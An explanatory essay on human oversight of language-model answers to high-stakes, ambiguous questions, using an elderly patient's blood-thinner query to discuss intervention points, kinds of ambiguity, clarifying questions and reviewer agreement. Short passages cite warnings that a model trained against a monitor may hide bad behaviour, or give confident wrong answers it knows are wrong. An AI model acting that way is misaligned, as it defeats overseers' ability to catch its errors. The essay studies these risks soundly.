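# Human judgement in language-model question answering when the stakes are high and the question is ambiguous

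## Where a person can enter a question-answering system

A question-answering system takes a question and returns an answer, both in ordinary language. Today it usually runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue a passage piece by piece. People ask these systems about medicine, law and money, where a wrong answer can do lasting harm, and lawmakers and developers have responded by asking for a person somewhere in the process. This is usually called human oversight, a term that covers very different jobs. A doctor who signs off a drafted letter and an auditor who reads a sample of last month's transcripts are both overseeing a system, but they see different things at different times and can catch different mistakes.

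### A high-stakes question

A hypothetical 78-year-old man has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart. A clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke, so he takes an anticoagulant (blood thinner), which makes clots less likely but bleeding more dangerous. He has fallen twice this year. He types, "Should I stop taking my blood thinner?"

His question is high-stakes because a wrong answer could cause a large loss that nobody can undo. Size alone would not be enough. A big payment to the wrong account is serious, but a bank can often get the money back, whereas a stroke or a bleed inside the skull can leave permanent damage. Reversibility also helps determine which systems count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. In *Article 7*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the relevant provision, outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights do not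 count as easily reversible. The stakes also depend on who is asking. If a pharmacology student typed the same question while revising for an exam, a wrong answer might only lose them a mark.

The system will almost certainly reply in clear, confident prose, but that does little to settle the question. *History of falls in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Romiti, Corica and colleagues, 2025) followed 20,875 patients in an international registry. Those with a history of falls had 2.8 major bleeds per 100 person-years (100 people followed for one year), compared with 1.2 among the rest. They also had more clots, 2.7 compared with 1.3. A model can write an equally smooth paragraph from either the bleeding or the clotting figures, and the two paragraphs would lead the man to opposite decisions.

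Regina, Girod and colleagues (2025) studied 2,154 Swiss patients on anticoagulants, 180 of whom fell more than once a year, in *Risk of major bleeding in recurrent fallers receiving anticoagulation for atrial fibrillation*. After adjustment, the recurrent fallers' rate of major bleeding was 1.16 times that of the others, with a confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.82, so the result is compatible with anything from about a quarter less bleeding to about four-fifths more. Bleeding from injury was clearly more common among the recurrent fallers (16.7% against 9.2%). An older retrospective study had found a threefold hazard of major bleeding, but it was based on only 76 patients. All of this work compares people who fall with people who do not, whereas the man wants to compare taking the drug with stopping it in his own case. He has not mentioned which drug he takes, how well his kidneys work,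 whether he has bled before or why he fell.

A user cannot count on noticing a poor answer. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants could not tell AI-written medical answers from doctors' answers, and rated even the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors'.

### From question to released answer

Between the man's question and the reply on his screen there are several points at which somebody could step in.

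| Step | What a person can do | In the man's case |
|---|---|---|
| The question arrives | Clarify it or supply a fact | A nurse asks how he fell and which drug he takes |
| The model samples candidate answers | See how far they differ | A pharmacist notices that the candidates split |
| Models produce arguments or critiques | Question them, check their sources | The pharmacist opens the study that one argument cites |
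| The system selects one answer | Judge between the candidates | A doctor chooses, in place of a vote |
| The answer waits for release | Check, change or veto it | The doctor holds it back and telephones him |
| The answer has gone out | Audit a sample | The clinic reads fifty of last month's answers on anticoagulants |

At the start, a person can find out what the user means and add what the user left out. Different kinds of ambiguity call for different responses. More computation can't recover a fact the model never had. *Context Over Compute Human-in-the-Loop Outperforms Iterative Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Interview Answer Quality* (2026) reports a small experiment on job-interview answers in which repeated automated revision rescued 21 of 25 weak answers, while revision with personal details from a human rescued all 25. If the two methods were equally good, all four differences would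 favour the same method one time in eight, so the result supports the idea only weakly.

Next the model samples. It picks each piece of text by a weighted draw, which means that the same question can produce a different answer on each run, and many systems use this to generate several candidate answers, meaning answers among which the system has not yet chosen. Researchers measure the benefit with Pass@k, which *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) uses for the probability that at least one of *k* samples is correct. If the model gets a given question right with probability *p* on each independent draw, then

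Pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

When *p* is 0.3, ten samples have about a 97% chance of including a right answer, but a user who receives one of them at random gets a right answer only 30% of the time. Closing that gap depends on choosing well among the samples. Extra samples help little when *p* is close to zero, as it may be for the man if every candidate answer lacks the same fact about his kidneys.

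Before a judge decides between competing answers, the system may generate material to inform the decision. A model can write a critique that lists the flaws in a candidate answer, or two models can debate, each arguing for a different answer. The judge can be a person or a language model, which is then called a model judge. A human judge can question an argument at this stage or look up the source behind it.

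Answer selection then picks one candidate by vote, score, debate or human choice. *Features as Rewards* (2026) combines voting and scoring in a system that decides whether to correct, retract or maintain a statement. The system samples several candidates, finds the most common of the three decisions, and picks the highest-scoring candidate with that decision. This method takes little compute, but it can hide disagreement among the candidates. In the man's case, if seven out of ten candidates reach one conclusion and three reach another, the vote discards the three and he never learns that they existed. A majority among samples shows what the model tends to produce, which is good evidence only on questions where the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one.

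A reviewer comes in after selection, checks the single proposed answer, and may approve, change or reject it. Unlike a judge, a reviewer has no other candidate answers to compare it with. Reviewers can also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer when their own check should have led them to reject it. The European Commission's *Article 14* text of July 2026 requires high-risk systems to be designed to help overseers stay aware of this tendency. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, and to stop the system safely.

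*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical system built around the reviewer's step. Google's g-AMIE interviews the patient but is instructed to withhold any diagnosis or treatment plan. It drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. A physician edits both, then either authorises the message or calls for a follow-up consultation. In a trial with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios, the physicians authorised the message, edited or not, in 93.3% of cases. Their edits did not improve the quality of the diagnosis in 93.3% of scenarios, and made it worse in 21.7%. The physicians' unfamiliarity with the workflow may partly explain this, but a physician's approval does not guarantee that the review improved the answer.

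A busy clinic cannot send every answer to a doctor, so it needs a rule for deferral, which means passing a question from the model to a person. Sometimes a model applies the rule. *Edit Discovery in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to pick, within a fixed budget, the answers in a batch that are most likely to contain an error. The model sees only the questions and answers, and it may pick none. The human corrector never sees the errors that this model misses.

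Auditing answers after release comes too late to help the person affected, though it can reveal a fault that runs through hundreds of answers. It is also tedious. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that auditors may face a stream of cases that are nearly all fine, which makes it hard to stay alert for the rare failure.

### What the human input is for

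Suppose the doctor strikes out a sentence in the draft answer to the 78-year-old. The edit corrects that answer. The developer may also use it to train the system, which changes later answers. Or someone may count it along with many other edits to measure how often the system makes mistakes. *AI Alignment*, a survey of the field by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), bases its whole account on the difference between training a system and gathering evidence about it.

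The g-AMIE study used a different group of people for each of the three purposes. Overseeing physicians corrected the drafts. Medical students had labelled medical advice in earlier dialogues, and the team used those labels to tune the component that keeps such advice out of the conversation. Another 19 physicians, who had not treated anyone in the study, rated the results against the facts written into each scenario.

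The separation matters because mistakes have different consequences in each role. A doctor who wrongly deletes a sentence misleads one patient, but a rater with the same blind spot who works on training data can pass it on to every later user. AISI's agenda lists many sources of such systematic error, from limited attention to raters' own prior opinions. An error in measurement misleads people about how far to trust the system. Corrections are also a poor measure of the system's overall error rate when the cases were selected for review. If doctors change 40% of the answers that a filter flagged as suspicious, that figure doesn't estimate the error rate among the answers the filter let through.

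Training a system on a measurement can also make that measurement less reliable. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) warn that using a monitor as a training signal could produce a system that hides bad behaviour instead of stopping it. By the same reasoning, a developer who wants a reliable measurement should keep some human judgements out of training.

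### Ground truth and scalable oversight

To score the judgements of a system, or of the people who oversee it, a researcher needs ground truth, meaning the correct answer or the actual state of affairs. The g-AMIE trial had ground truth because each scenario fixed the patient's condition before the actor began typing. The team could therefore report that the system's leading diagnosis matched the intended condition in 81.7% of scenarios.

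The man with the blood thinner will either stop taking it or carry on, and nobody will see how the other course would have gone. Even a bad outcome would be weak evidence about the advice he was given. Patients who have fallen have clots at a rate of 2.7 per 100 person-years, so most will get through a given year without one even if they were advised badly, and a patient who was advised well could still have a stroke. AISI's agenda assumes that the quality of outputs is knowable in theory, "even if this is not immediately discernible", but in his case it may never be discernible.

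The lack of ground truth makes oversight itself hard to test. A clinic's log records that a doctor approved an answer, but not whether the answer was sound or she missed an error. Even across a thousand entries, a careful reviewer and a careless one can leave similar records. Researchers address this by using questions with known answers and withholding those answers from the judges, but such questions may differ in kind from the ones people most need help with.

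Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise systems with more knowledge or ability than they have. AISI describes the common idea as reducing a hard problem to easier ones that people can judge reliably, for instance by giving the judge a model as an assistant or by staging a debate. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as the gap in capability widens, and they do not plan to rely on human overseers alone for sufficiently powerful systems. One failure they consider is a confident wrong answer that passes human scrutiny even though the system has the information that it is wrong. In sandwiching, the standard experiment in this field, a non-expert supervises a capable model using the method under test, and an expert then assesses the result. The expert's assessment serves as ground truth, so the experiment can be no more reliable than that assessment.

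### Approval and conversation

In one-off approval, a person accepts or refuses a finished answer. In interactive oversight, the person questions the system and uses its replies to revise the question, the answer or their own opinion. A doctor who reads a draft answer about anticoagulants and signs it has given one-off approval. If she first asks what the system assumed about the patient's falls, corrects the assumption and has the system answer again, the oversight is interactive.

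Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, argue for conversation before the work starts, because an early misunderstanding is hard to reverse once a model has built on it. Their test case is a non-expert who wants a website but can describe it only vaguely. The system splits the job into a tree of small decisions and asks a multiple-choice or ranking question about each, which the user can also answer with "don't care" or "don't know". It updates the remaining questions after each exchange, then writes a requirements document, which is scored by the share of the user's real requirements it satisfies.

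| Model writing the document | No conversation | Free conversation | Structured questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The headline gain of 54% is for Gemini, measured against free conversation. Measured against no conversation, the gain is about 19% for Gemini and under 4% for Claude. Free conversation did worse than no conversation with two of the three models. Talking to a system evidently does not help in itself, and much of the benefit comes from the form of the questions.

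These scores come from 37 test cases in which one language model played the user and another did the grading. Zhou and colleagues checked both against people, but those checks don't remove the simulated user's advantage. It had a complete description of the website it was supposed to want, so it had an answer to every question. A real person may not have an answer yet, as when a man of 78 knows what he typed but hasn't decided whether he fears a stroke more than a bleed.

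## Kinds of ambiguity and what each asks of a person

A question can have more than one defensible answer because its wording has several readings, a fact about the case is missing, the evidence conflicts, or the values that bear on it are unsettled. The man with the blood thinner has not yet formed a preference, and medical knowledge alone cannot settle it for him. Many researchers use "ambiguity" only for unclear wording. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls missing facts "underspecification" and studies them separately. Counting all four as ambiguity is more useful for deciding where a person should come in, because any of them can lead a system to a fluent answer that is wrong for this man, and a different person could prevent the error in each case.

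### Four kinds, tested on one question

"Should I stop taking my blood thinner?" has several readings. "Blood thinner" could mean an anticoagulant or, as many people use the term, aspirin, which works differently and is a different decision to stop. "Stop" could mean permanently or for two days around a tooth extraction. Wording is ambiguous when its readings call for conflicting answers. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines ambiguity by this conflict alone, so a question is ambiguous if its valid answers cannot all be true under one reading. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi and Atlanta exclude each other, but "Where is the Colosseum?" is not, because Rome, Italy and Europe can all be true.

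A fact is missing when the question's meaning is clear but the right answer depends on something it leaves out. Many omitted facts don't affect the answer, though. Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *When to Stop Asking*, call a case determinable when no possible value of the missing facts could change the conclusion. Their example is CHADS₂, a simple score for stroke risk in atrial fibrillation. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. Two points or more count as high risk.

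The man's age gives him one point, so his total could be anything from 1 to 6. If he adds that he has high blood pressure, he reaches 2 and nothing else can take him out of the high-risk group. If he says instead that he has no heart failure, high blood pressure or diabetes, the system has three more facts but still can't classify him, because an earlier stroke would raise his score from 1 to 3. The score covers only stroke risk and doesn't determine whether he should stop, but the same test of whether a different value would change the answer also works for his kidneys or his previous bleeds.

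Evidence conflicts when the question's meaning and the facts are settled but the available studies support different answers, or competent experts read the same studies differently. One cardiologist might read the Swiss study of recurrent fallers and see no reason to stop the drug, while another might give more weight to its figures on bleeding from injury.

People can agree on the probabilities and still want different things because their values differ. *Japanese Patients’ and Physicians’ Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation* reports a survey in which 152 patients and 164 physicians chose between hypothetical treatments. The patients' choices implied that a disabling stroke mattered 2.6 times as much as a major bleed outside the skull, and the physicians' preferences were different. If a drug causes two extra bleeds of this kind for every disabling stroke it prevents,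 a patient with the average weighting would be right to take it, and someone who dreads the two events equally would be right to refuse it.

Average preferences are a poor substitute for asking the individual. In the same survey, patients rated a disabling stroke as 16 times as important as a clinically relevant non-major bleed. Yet *Patient preferences for stroke prevention treatments in atrial fibrillation in Asia* cites a study in which Japanese patients would accept only a 2.2% increase in the risk of such bleeds for a 1% cut in the risk of disabling stroke, while American patients would accept 6.3%. Differences in design may explain part of the gap between 16 and 2.2, but a system that used either figure would still be guessing at this man's preferences.

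### Ambiguous or merely difficult

A difficult question has one right answer, which someone could establish by using the available evidence properly. An example is whether a particular antifungal tablet interacts with a particular anticoagulant. A model may get this wrong, but a pharmacist can look it up, and more samples or a better reference work may also help. These methods can't establish what a person meant by a question, such as whether the man was referring to aspirin.

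One way to tell ambiguity from difficulty is to imagine giving the question, unchanged, to someone who has read everything ever published. The question is ambiguous if she has to ask "Which drug?" or "Which would be worse for you?", and only difficult if she can answer it as it stands. Questions on which the evidence conflicts are borderline cases. There is presumably a fact about whether men like this one do better on the drug or off it, and a large enough trial might find it, but nobody can look it up today.

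A system cannot easily tell from its own candidate answers whether a question is ambiguous. The answers may split seven to three because the question has two readings, or because it has one and the model is unreliable on it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Detect Before You Disambiguate* to methods that treat scattered answers as a sign of ambiguity. Lee and colleagues point out that invented facts add variety where there is no ambiguity, while gaps in a model's knowledge can hide ambiguity by making its answers agree. For example, a model that had only encountered one Georgia would name the same city every time it was asked for Georgia's capital.

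### Who can settle what

A user who asks a question for someone else may not be able to clear up everything that is unclear. Suppose a patient's daughter types a question for him. She is worried about the second fall, but he lives in a care home and his doctor has his blood results.

| What is open | Who can settle it | What that person supplies |
|---|---|---|
| The wording | The daughter, who asked | She meant the anticoagulant, and stopping for good |
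| A missing fact | The doctor's surgery, or the carer who saw the fall | His kidney results, and whether he hit his head |
| Conflicting evidence | A cardiologist or specialist pharmacist | How far the studies of fallers apply to him |
| The weighing of outcomes | The father | Whether he would rather risk a bleed or a stroke |

Even a good cardiologist cannot know what the daughter meant. She can explain her own words but may not know what her father's last blood test showed. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of health conversations with chatbots, notes that even patients writing about themselves leave out important details, partly because they don't know which ones are important. A request to "tell me more" won't fix that, but a specific question might, provided it reaches someone who knows the answer.

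The father has a claim to the last row because he will live with the stroke or the bleed, not because he has expertise. *Limitations in Contemporary Pharmacological Stroke Prevention Therapies in Atrial Fibrillation* reports that fewer patients would take anticoagulants based on their own preferences than guidelines would suggest. Its authors partly see this as something for doctors to change through education, and some of those patients may misjudge the risks. But when a patient understands the risks and still refuses, the remaining disagreement is about what matters, and a guideline has no special authority over that.

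An expert can help him find out what he prefers. *Values and preferences in oral anticoagulation in patients with atrial fibrillation* sets out a protocol for doing this with patients and clinicians. An interviewer uses illustrated boards to describe major and minor strokes, major bleeding and the burdens of treatment, then asks whether the person would choose the drug given stated chances of each. If dementia prevents the father from taking part, somebody has to decide for him, which is harder than stating one's own wishes.

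Most serious questions contain more than one kind of ambiguity, and the order in which they are resolved matters. There is no point in ordering a kidney test before finding out that the daughter meant aspirin, and the father can't sensibly weigh the risks until someone has estimated them. Huang and colleagues found something similar in tasks built from clinical decision trees, where an early finding determines which later questions are relevant. Models that gathered facts in the wrong order gave less accurate final answers, even when they eventually had all the facts they needed.

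### How models handle ambiguous questions

Much of the research on language models and ambiguity grew out of *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020). The researchers paid workers to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. More than half of the questions in the development and test sets had several answers. "When did Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone come out?" looks clear unless the reader knows that the film premiered in London twelve days before its general release. In a sample of 100 ambiguous items, unclear references to events were the most common problem (39%), followed by unclear properties (27%) and unclear names (23%). The task required a system to list all the answers, each with a version of the question rewritten to fit it, without asking the user anything.

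*Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) presented 5,653 ambiguous questions, each paired with a clarifying question that a language model drafted and people revised where necessary. Lee and colleagues later re-examined the original labels and judged 206 supposedly ambiguous questions to be unambiguous. One asked where the oldest bristlecone pine stands, and the answers listed as different were a peak, a state and a country that all describe the location of the same tree.

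In early tests, language models did poorly at identifying what an ambiguous sentence could mean. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, had linguists annotate sentence pairs such as "John and Anna are married" and "John and Anna are not a couple", which contradict each other only if the first means that John and Anna are married to each other. Crowdworkers accepted GPT-4's attempts to spell out the possible readings in 32% of a sample of 50 cases, compared with about 90% for the linguists' own.

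GPT-4 is now several generations old, but more recent work still finds that models answer ambiguous questions when they could ask for clarification. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of them labelled ambiguous. When prompted to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones, commonly in 60–80% of cases. When the prompt contained only the question, more than 95% of responses typically included an answer, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions rarer. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards direct answers, which is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it.

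The recognition figure somewhat overstates the models' ability. Most of them were noticeably worse at recognising unambiguous questions, so part of their success came from calling too many questions ambiguous. *Trick or Neat* (2025) likewise found that some models lean towards "yes" when asked whether a sentence is ambiguous. Chen and colleagues used a measure that removes this advantage, the chance that a model gives a random ambiguous question a higher ambiguity score than a random unambiguous one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Three open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, asked directly about text questions, scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

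A common way to detect ambiguity is to have a model rephrase the question several times and check whether the answers change. But a model that rephrases "Should I stop my blood thinner?" may settle on one reading and remove the ambiguity the method is meant to reveal. Chen and colleagues tried small mechanical edits instead, such as swapping in a synonym or expanding "who's" to "who is", and measured how much the answers varied. Their best score on text was 0.65, which is better than chance, but the detector would still rank about a third of such pairs the wrong way round.

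These tests all concern wording. When facts are missing, the newest models do well in some settings and badly in others. Watanabe and colleagues showed each model two patients with incomplete records and asked which record was sufficient to apply a clinical score. They then added a relevant fact to a record, chosen so that an insufficient record stayed insufficient. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.5 picked the wrong patient in 34% of 120 pairs, and in 53% once the insufficient record had the extra fact. At its highest reasoning setting, its errors rose from two to six, which could be chance. Claude Opus 4.5's error rate at high reasoning rose from 12.5% to 23.3%. These models tend to treat a record with a lot of information as sufficient, even when it lacks facts the score requires.

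A system that underestimates how much information is missing stops asking too early. Huang and colleagues found that models almost never called an incomplete problem complete. But in logic problems with two missing facts, the models underestimated the number missing more than four times as often as they overestimated it. Each model identified the exact pair of facts it needed in at most 40% of those problems. Counting correct final answers can conceal this weakness. In an older medical benchmark, a 30-billion-parameter model got 60–70% of cases right from the opening information alone.

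Much depends on whether the system has an explicit option to ask. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) had three models choose between giving a diagnosis, requesting one more fact and handing the case to a clinician. They used 50 synthetic cases, each at four stages of completeness. In 137 of the 200 resulting situations, the models did not all choose the same action, despite having the same evidence. Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more in 80% of cases when it had a quarter of the evidence, and in half of cases when it had all of it. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis 92% of the time with three-quarters of the evidence. Whether a patient is asked for more information may therefore depend as much on which model the clinic chose as on the patient's case.

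### What a clarifying question is worth

Suppose that the system thinks the man means his anticoagulant with probability 0.6 and aspirin with probability 0.4. Acting on the wrong reading costs 100, in whatever units measure harm to him, and asking him a question costs 5 in time and patience. If the system goes ahead with the likelier reading, it expects to lose 0.4 × 100 = 40. If it asks first, that loss disappears. Asking saves an expected 40 for a price of 5, a net gain of 35. In general, with probability *p* on the likeliest reading, a loss *L* from a wrong one and a cost *c* for the question, the system should ask when

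(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*.

With these penalties, the model should ask unless it is at least 95% sure. If the penalty for a mistake were only 10, asking would reduce the expected penalty by 4 but add 5, so guessing would be better.

This calculation assumes that the man can answer and that the model gets the answer right once it has the right reading. The table shows what happens when one of these assumptions fails. It also assumes that a wrong reading always produces a wrong answer.

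| What fails | Net saving from asking | Asking pays only if |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 − 5 = 35 | (it pays) |
| He can answer with probability *a*, and otherwise says "I don't know" | 40*a* − 5 | *a* is above 0.125 |
| He always replies, but is right with probability *r*, and the system believes him | 100(*r* − 0.6) − 5 | *r* is above 0.65 |
| The model is right with probability *m* once it knows the reading | 40*m* − 5 | *m* is above 0.125 |

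If a person answers "I don't know", it does little damage because the system can fall back on its best guess, but a confident wrong answer is much worse. The man can probably read the name on the packet, so the system should ask him for it. He may say his kidneys are normal only because nobody has told him otherwise, so that question should go to the doctor's surgery.

In the last row, if *m* is 0.5, asking is still worthwhile because it reduces the expected loss by a net 15, from 70 to 55, but the man still has an even chance of a wrong answer. A clarifying question can also make a system readier to answer without making the answer better. Yang and Wu saw a hint of this with Qwen. When it chose which fact to uncover, it went on to give a diagnosis in 68% of 105 cases, compared with 57% when it received a random fact. That difference was statistically inconclusive, and Qwen's choices did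 not reliably produce more correct diagnoses.

A clarifying question is also useless if no answer would change what the system does. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) derives formally that a question cannot have positive information value if its answer doesn't change beliefs, permissions or the value of later actions. If the right advice is "don't stop anything until you have spoken to the surgery" whichever drug he means, the system can give that advice at once and leave the surgery to ask which drug it is.

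The idea that software should weigh the benefit of a question against the bother of answering it goes back to Eric Horvitz's design principles for systems that share control with a user, according to *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026). Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied it to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Value of Information*. The model estimates how good its best action would be after each possible reply to a question. It weights these values by the probability of each reply and averages them, then subtracts the value of acting now and a penalty for asking. In a guessing game that mixed animals (worth 1 point) with medical diagnoses (worth 10), this method scored 14.14 when the penalty was low, compared with 11.49 for the best rule based on a confidence threshold. Across all tasks and penalties, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative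 in 18 of 20 conditions.

The probabilities in this method come from the model, which is a serious weakness when the model is poorly calibrated. If the true probability of the likeliest reading is 0.6 and the model puts it at 0.97, it will calculate a saving of 3, not ask, and expose the man to an expected loss of 40. The burden of a question also varies. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person, where a question about one task uses up attention that another may need. A nurse who answers forty routine queries from a system in a morning has less time for an important one.

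People only partly follow this logic. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, asked 120 people to rate how likely they would be to seek clarification after an instruction such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" With two cabinets in the kitchen instead of one, the rating rose by about 20 points on a 100-point scale, and a third cabinet added nothing. Raising the stakes, for example from opening the wrong cabinet to breaking down the wrong door, added 4 to 5 points. *Act or Clarify?* presents these results as evidence of a rational trade-off. The ratings did move in the right directions, but participants in this experiment responded far more to the presence of doubt than to the stakes. A person who reviews medical answers may need a reminder of how serious an error would be.

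### When annotators disagree

Developers train and test models on examples that people have labelled. When these annotators disagree, developers usually reduce their labels to one, often by majority vote, and treat the rest as noise. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that this throws away information. She uses "human label variation" for plausible differences between careful annotators, which arise because the item is ambiguous, the annotator is unsure or several answers are acceptable. She cites earlier work that found such variation in at least 20% of one dataset. Single labels don't record which questions were open, so a model can't learn this from them, and developers can't use them to test whether its confidence on those questions was reasonable.

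Liu and colleagues provide some of the best support for her view. Nine crowdworkers labelled each ambiguous example, and their agreement was barely above chance (0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect). When the researchers replaced the ambiguous sentence with one explicit reading at a time, agreement rose to 0.67. Most of the annotators had read the ambiguous sentences competently but settled on different meanings.

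Some disagreement is still plain error, since people misread instructions, get bored or click the wrong box. If every label counts as a perspective, a developer has no grounds for removing the careless ones, and a model may learn to be uncertain about things that are clear. Plank accepts that separating error from variation remains an open problem. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to do it. Annotators explained each label they gave, then judged whether each label-explanation pair was valid, producing 7,732 judgements on 1,933 explanations for 500 items. GPT-4 found the errors better than the other automatic methods did, but worse than people. The procedure should catch slips, since few people will defend a label they chose by accident, but it is less likely to catch a misconception that all the annotators share.

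Asking for explanations would help with the blood thinner too. Imagine that ten pharmacists each label his question and three choose "stop". The labels alone don't show why they chose it. If one of the three misread a kidney result, her label is an error and should be discarded. If another took "blood thinner" to mean aspirin, somebody needs to ask the man what he meant. If the third finds a brain haemorrhage more frightening than a stroke, neither her preference nor those of the other seven should decide the matter for him.

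## How reliably people judge answers

A clinic that asks a pharmacist to check its language model's answers needs to know how far it can rely on her verdicts. That depends on how often she is right, whether she agrees with her colleagues, whether she would give the same verdict a month later, and whether she knows when she is guessing. A judge can do well on some of these and badly on others, so researchers measure them separately.

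### Four measures of a judge

| Measure | What it compares | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Her verdicts with the correct ones | Ground truth |
| Agreement | Her verdicts with another judge's | A second judge |
| Consistency | Her verdicts on the same answers at two different times | A repeat session |
| Calibration | Her stated confidence with the share of her verdicts that prove right | Ground truth and a record of her confidence |

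Reviewers can be consistent and agree with each other but still be wrong, though agreement and consistency are tempting substitutes for accuracy because measuring them doesn't require ground truth. Suppose two doctors review a draft answer that tells a patient on warfarin, an older anticoagulant, to treat a mouth infection with miconazole gel. Both approve it because they assume the gel stays in the mouth, and both would approve it again next month. But the body absorbs enough miconazole to strengthen the warfarin's effect, which can cause serious bleeding.

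*Neither Valid nor Reliable* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) uses measurement theory from the social sciences to distinguish random errors, which vary between measurements and make them unreliable, from systematic errors, which push every measurement in the same direction and make the results invalid. A second doctor's opinion can expose a random error in the first doctor's diagnosis, but it won't expose a mistake that both learned at medical school.

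If two judges give opposite verdicts on an answer that is either acceptable or not, exactly one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. For example, two doctors who disagree on 20% of answers have an average error rate of at least 10%. It could be much higher, because they could both be wrong about answers they agree on.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice, at different times. In cases of atypia, meaning abnormal cells that are not clearly cancerous, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If each biopsy has one correct diagnosis, at least one of the two readings was wrong in the other 47% of cases, so at least 23.5% of all readings of these cases were wrong.

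Calibration is how closely a judge's confidence in her verdicts matches how often they are right. A doctor who says she is 90% sure of each of 100 verdicts and gets 70 right is overconfident, and will probably ask for a second opinion too rarely. Good calibration doesn't imply accuracy. Someone who tosses a coin for every verdict and reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless as a reviewer.

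### Agreement beyond chance

Two judges who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which the judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each judge gave each verdict at their usual rate but ignored the answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

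Suppose two physicians review the same 100 answers. Each calls 90 of them acceptable, and they agree on 80. By chance, both would accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the answers and both would reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so *p*ₑ is 82%. Kappa is then

(0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = −0.02 / 0.18 ≈ −0.11.

The underlying counts show why the result is so poor.

| | Second physician accepts | Second physician rejects |
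|---|---|---|
| First physician accepts | 80 | 10 |
| First physician rejects | 10 | 0 |

The two physicians each rejected ten answers, but they never rejected the same one. Their 80% agreement is the lowest possible between two people who each reject ten answers in a hundred. The clinic should worry about this result if it employs them to catch bad answers.

The same 80% agreement would be respectable if each physician accepted half the answers, because chance agreement would then be 50% and kappa would be 0.6. Borgohain and Mariathas report a case in between, in which three language models sorted grading criteria into types. The models agreed 80% of the time, against 65% expected by chance, which gives a Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.43.

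Lopsided verdicts also lower chance-corrected agreement in real studies. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians marked answers from several language models, and two of the smaller models were wrong most of the time. Physicians often agreed about these two models' answers, but their agreement was lower after correction for chance. *Large language models show high clinical safety but differences in completeness* reports low agreement coefficients among ten rheumatology experts and discusses them in connection with how the scores were distributed. A low kappa can mean that the judges are careless, or only that almost all the answers deserved the same verdict, and a reader needs the table of counts to tell which.

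Kappa also varies with what people have to judge. Borgohain and Mariathas cite field trials of DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual, in which kappa for diagnosing major depression was 0.28 even though clinicians had structured criteria. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), two researchers independently checked whether cited sources were relevant to a clinical question, and kappa was 0.91. A clinic can expect reviewers to agree more about whether a source fits a draft than about whether the draft is good advice.

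### Physicians grading medical answers

HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, is one of the largest collections of expert verdicts on AI answers. Physicians judged whether a model's response to a conversation about health met a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas reanalysed 60,896 of these verdicts, which 186 physicians gave on 29,511 cases. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Nearly all cases had exactly two graders, so if each case has a correct verdict, one of the two was wrong whenever they disagreed, and the physicians' average error rate was at least about 11%.

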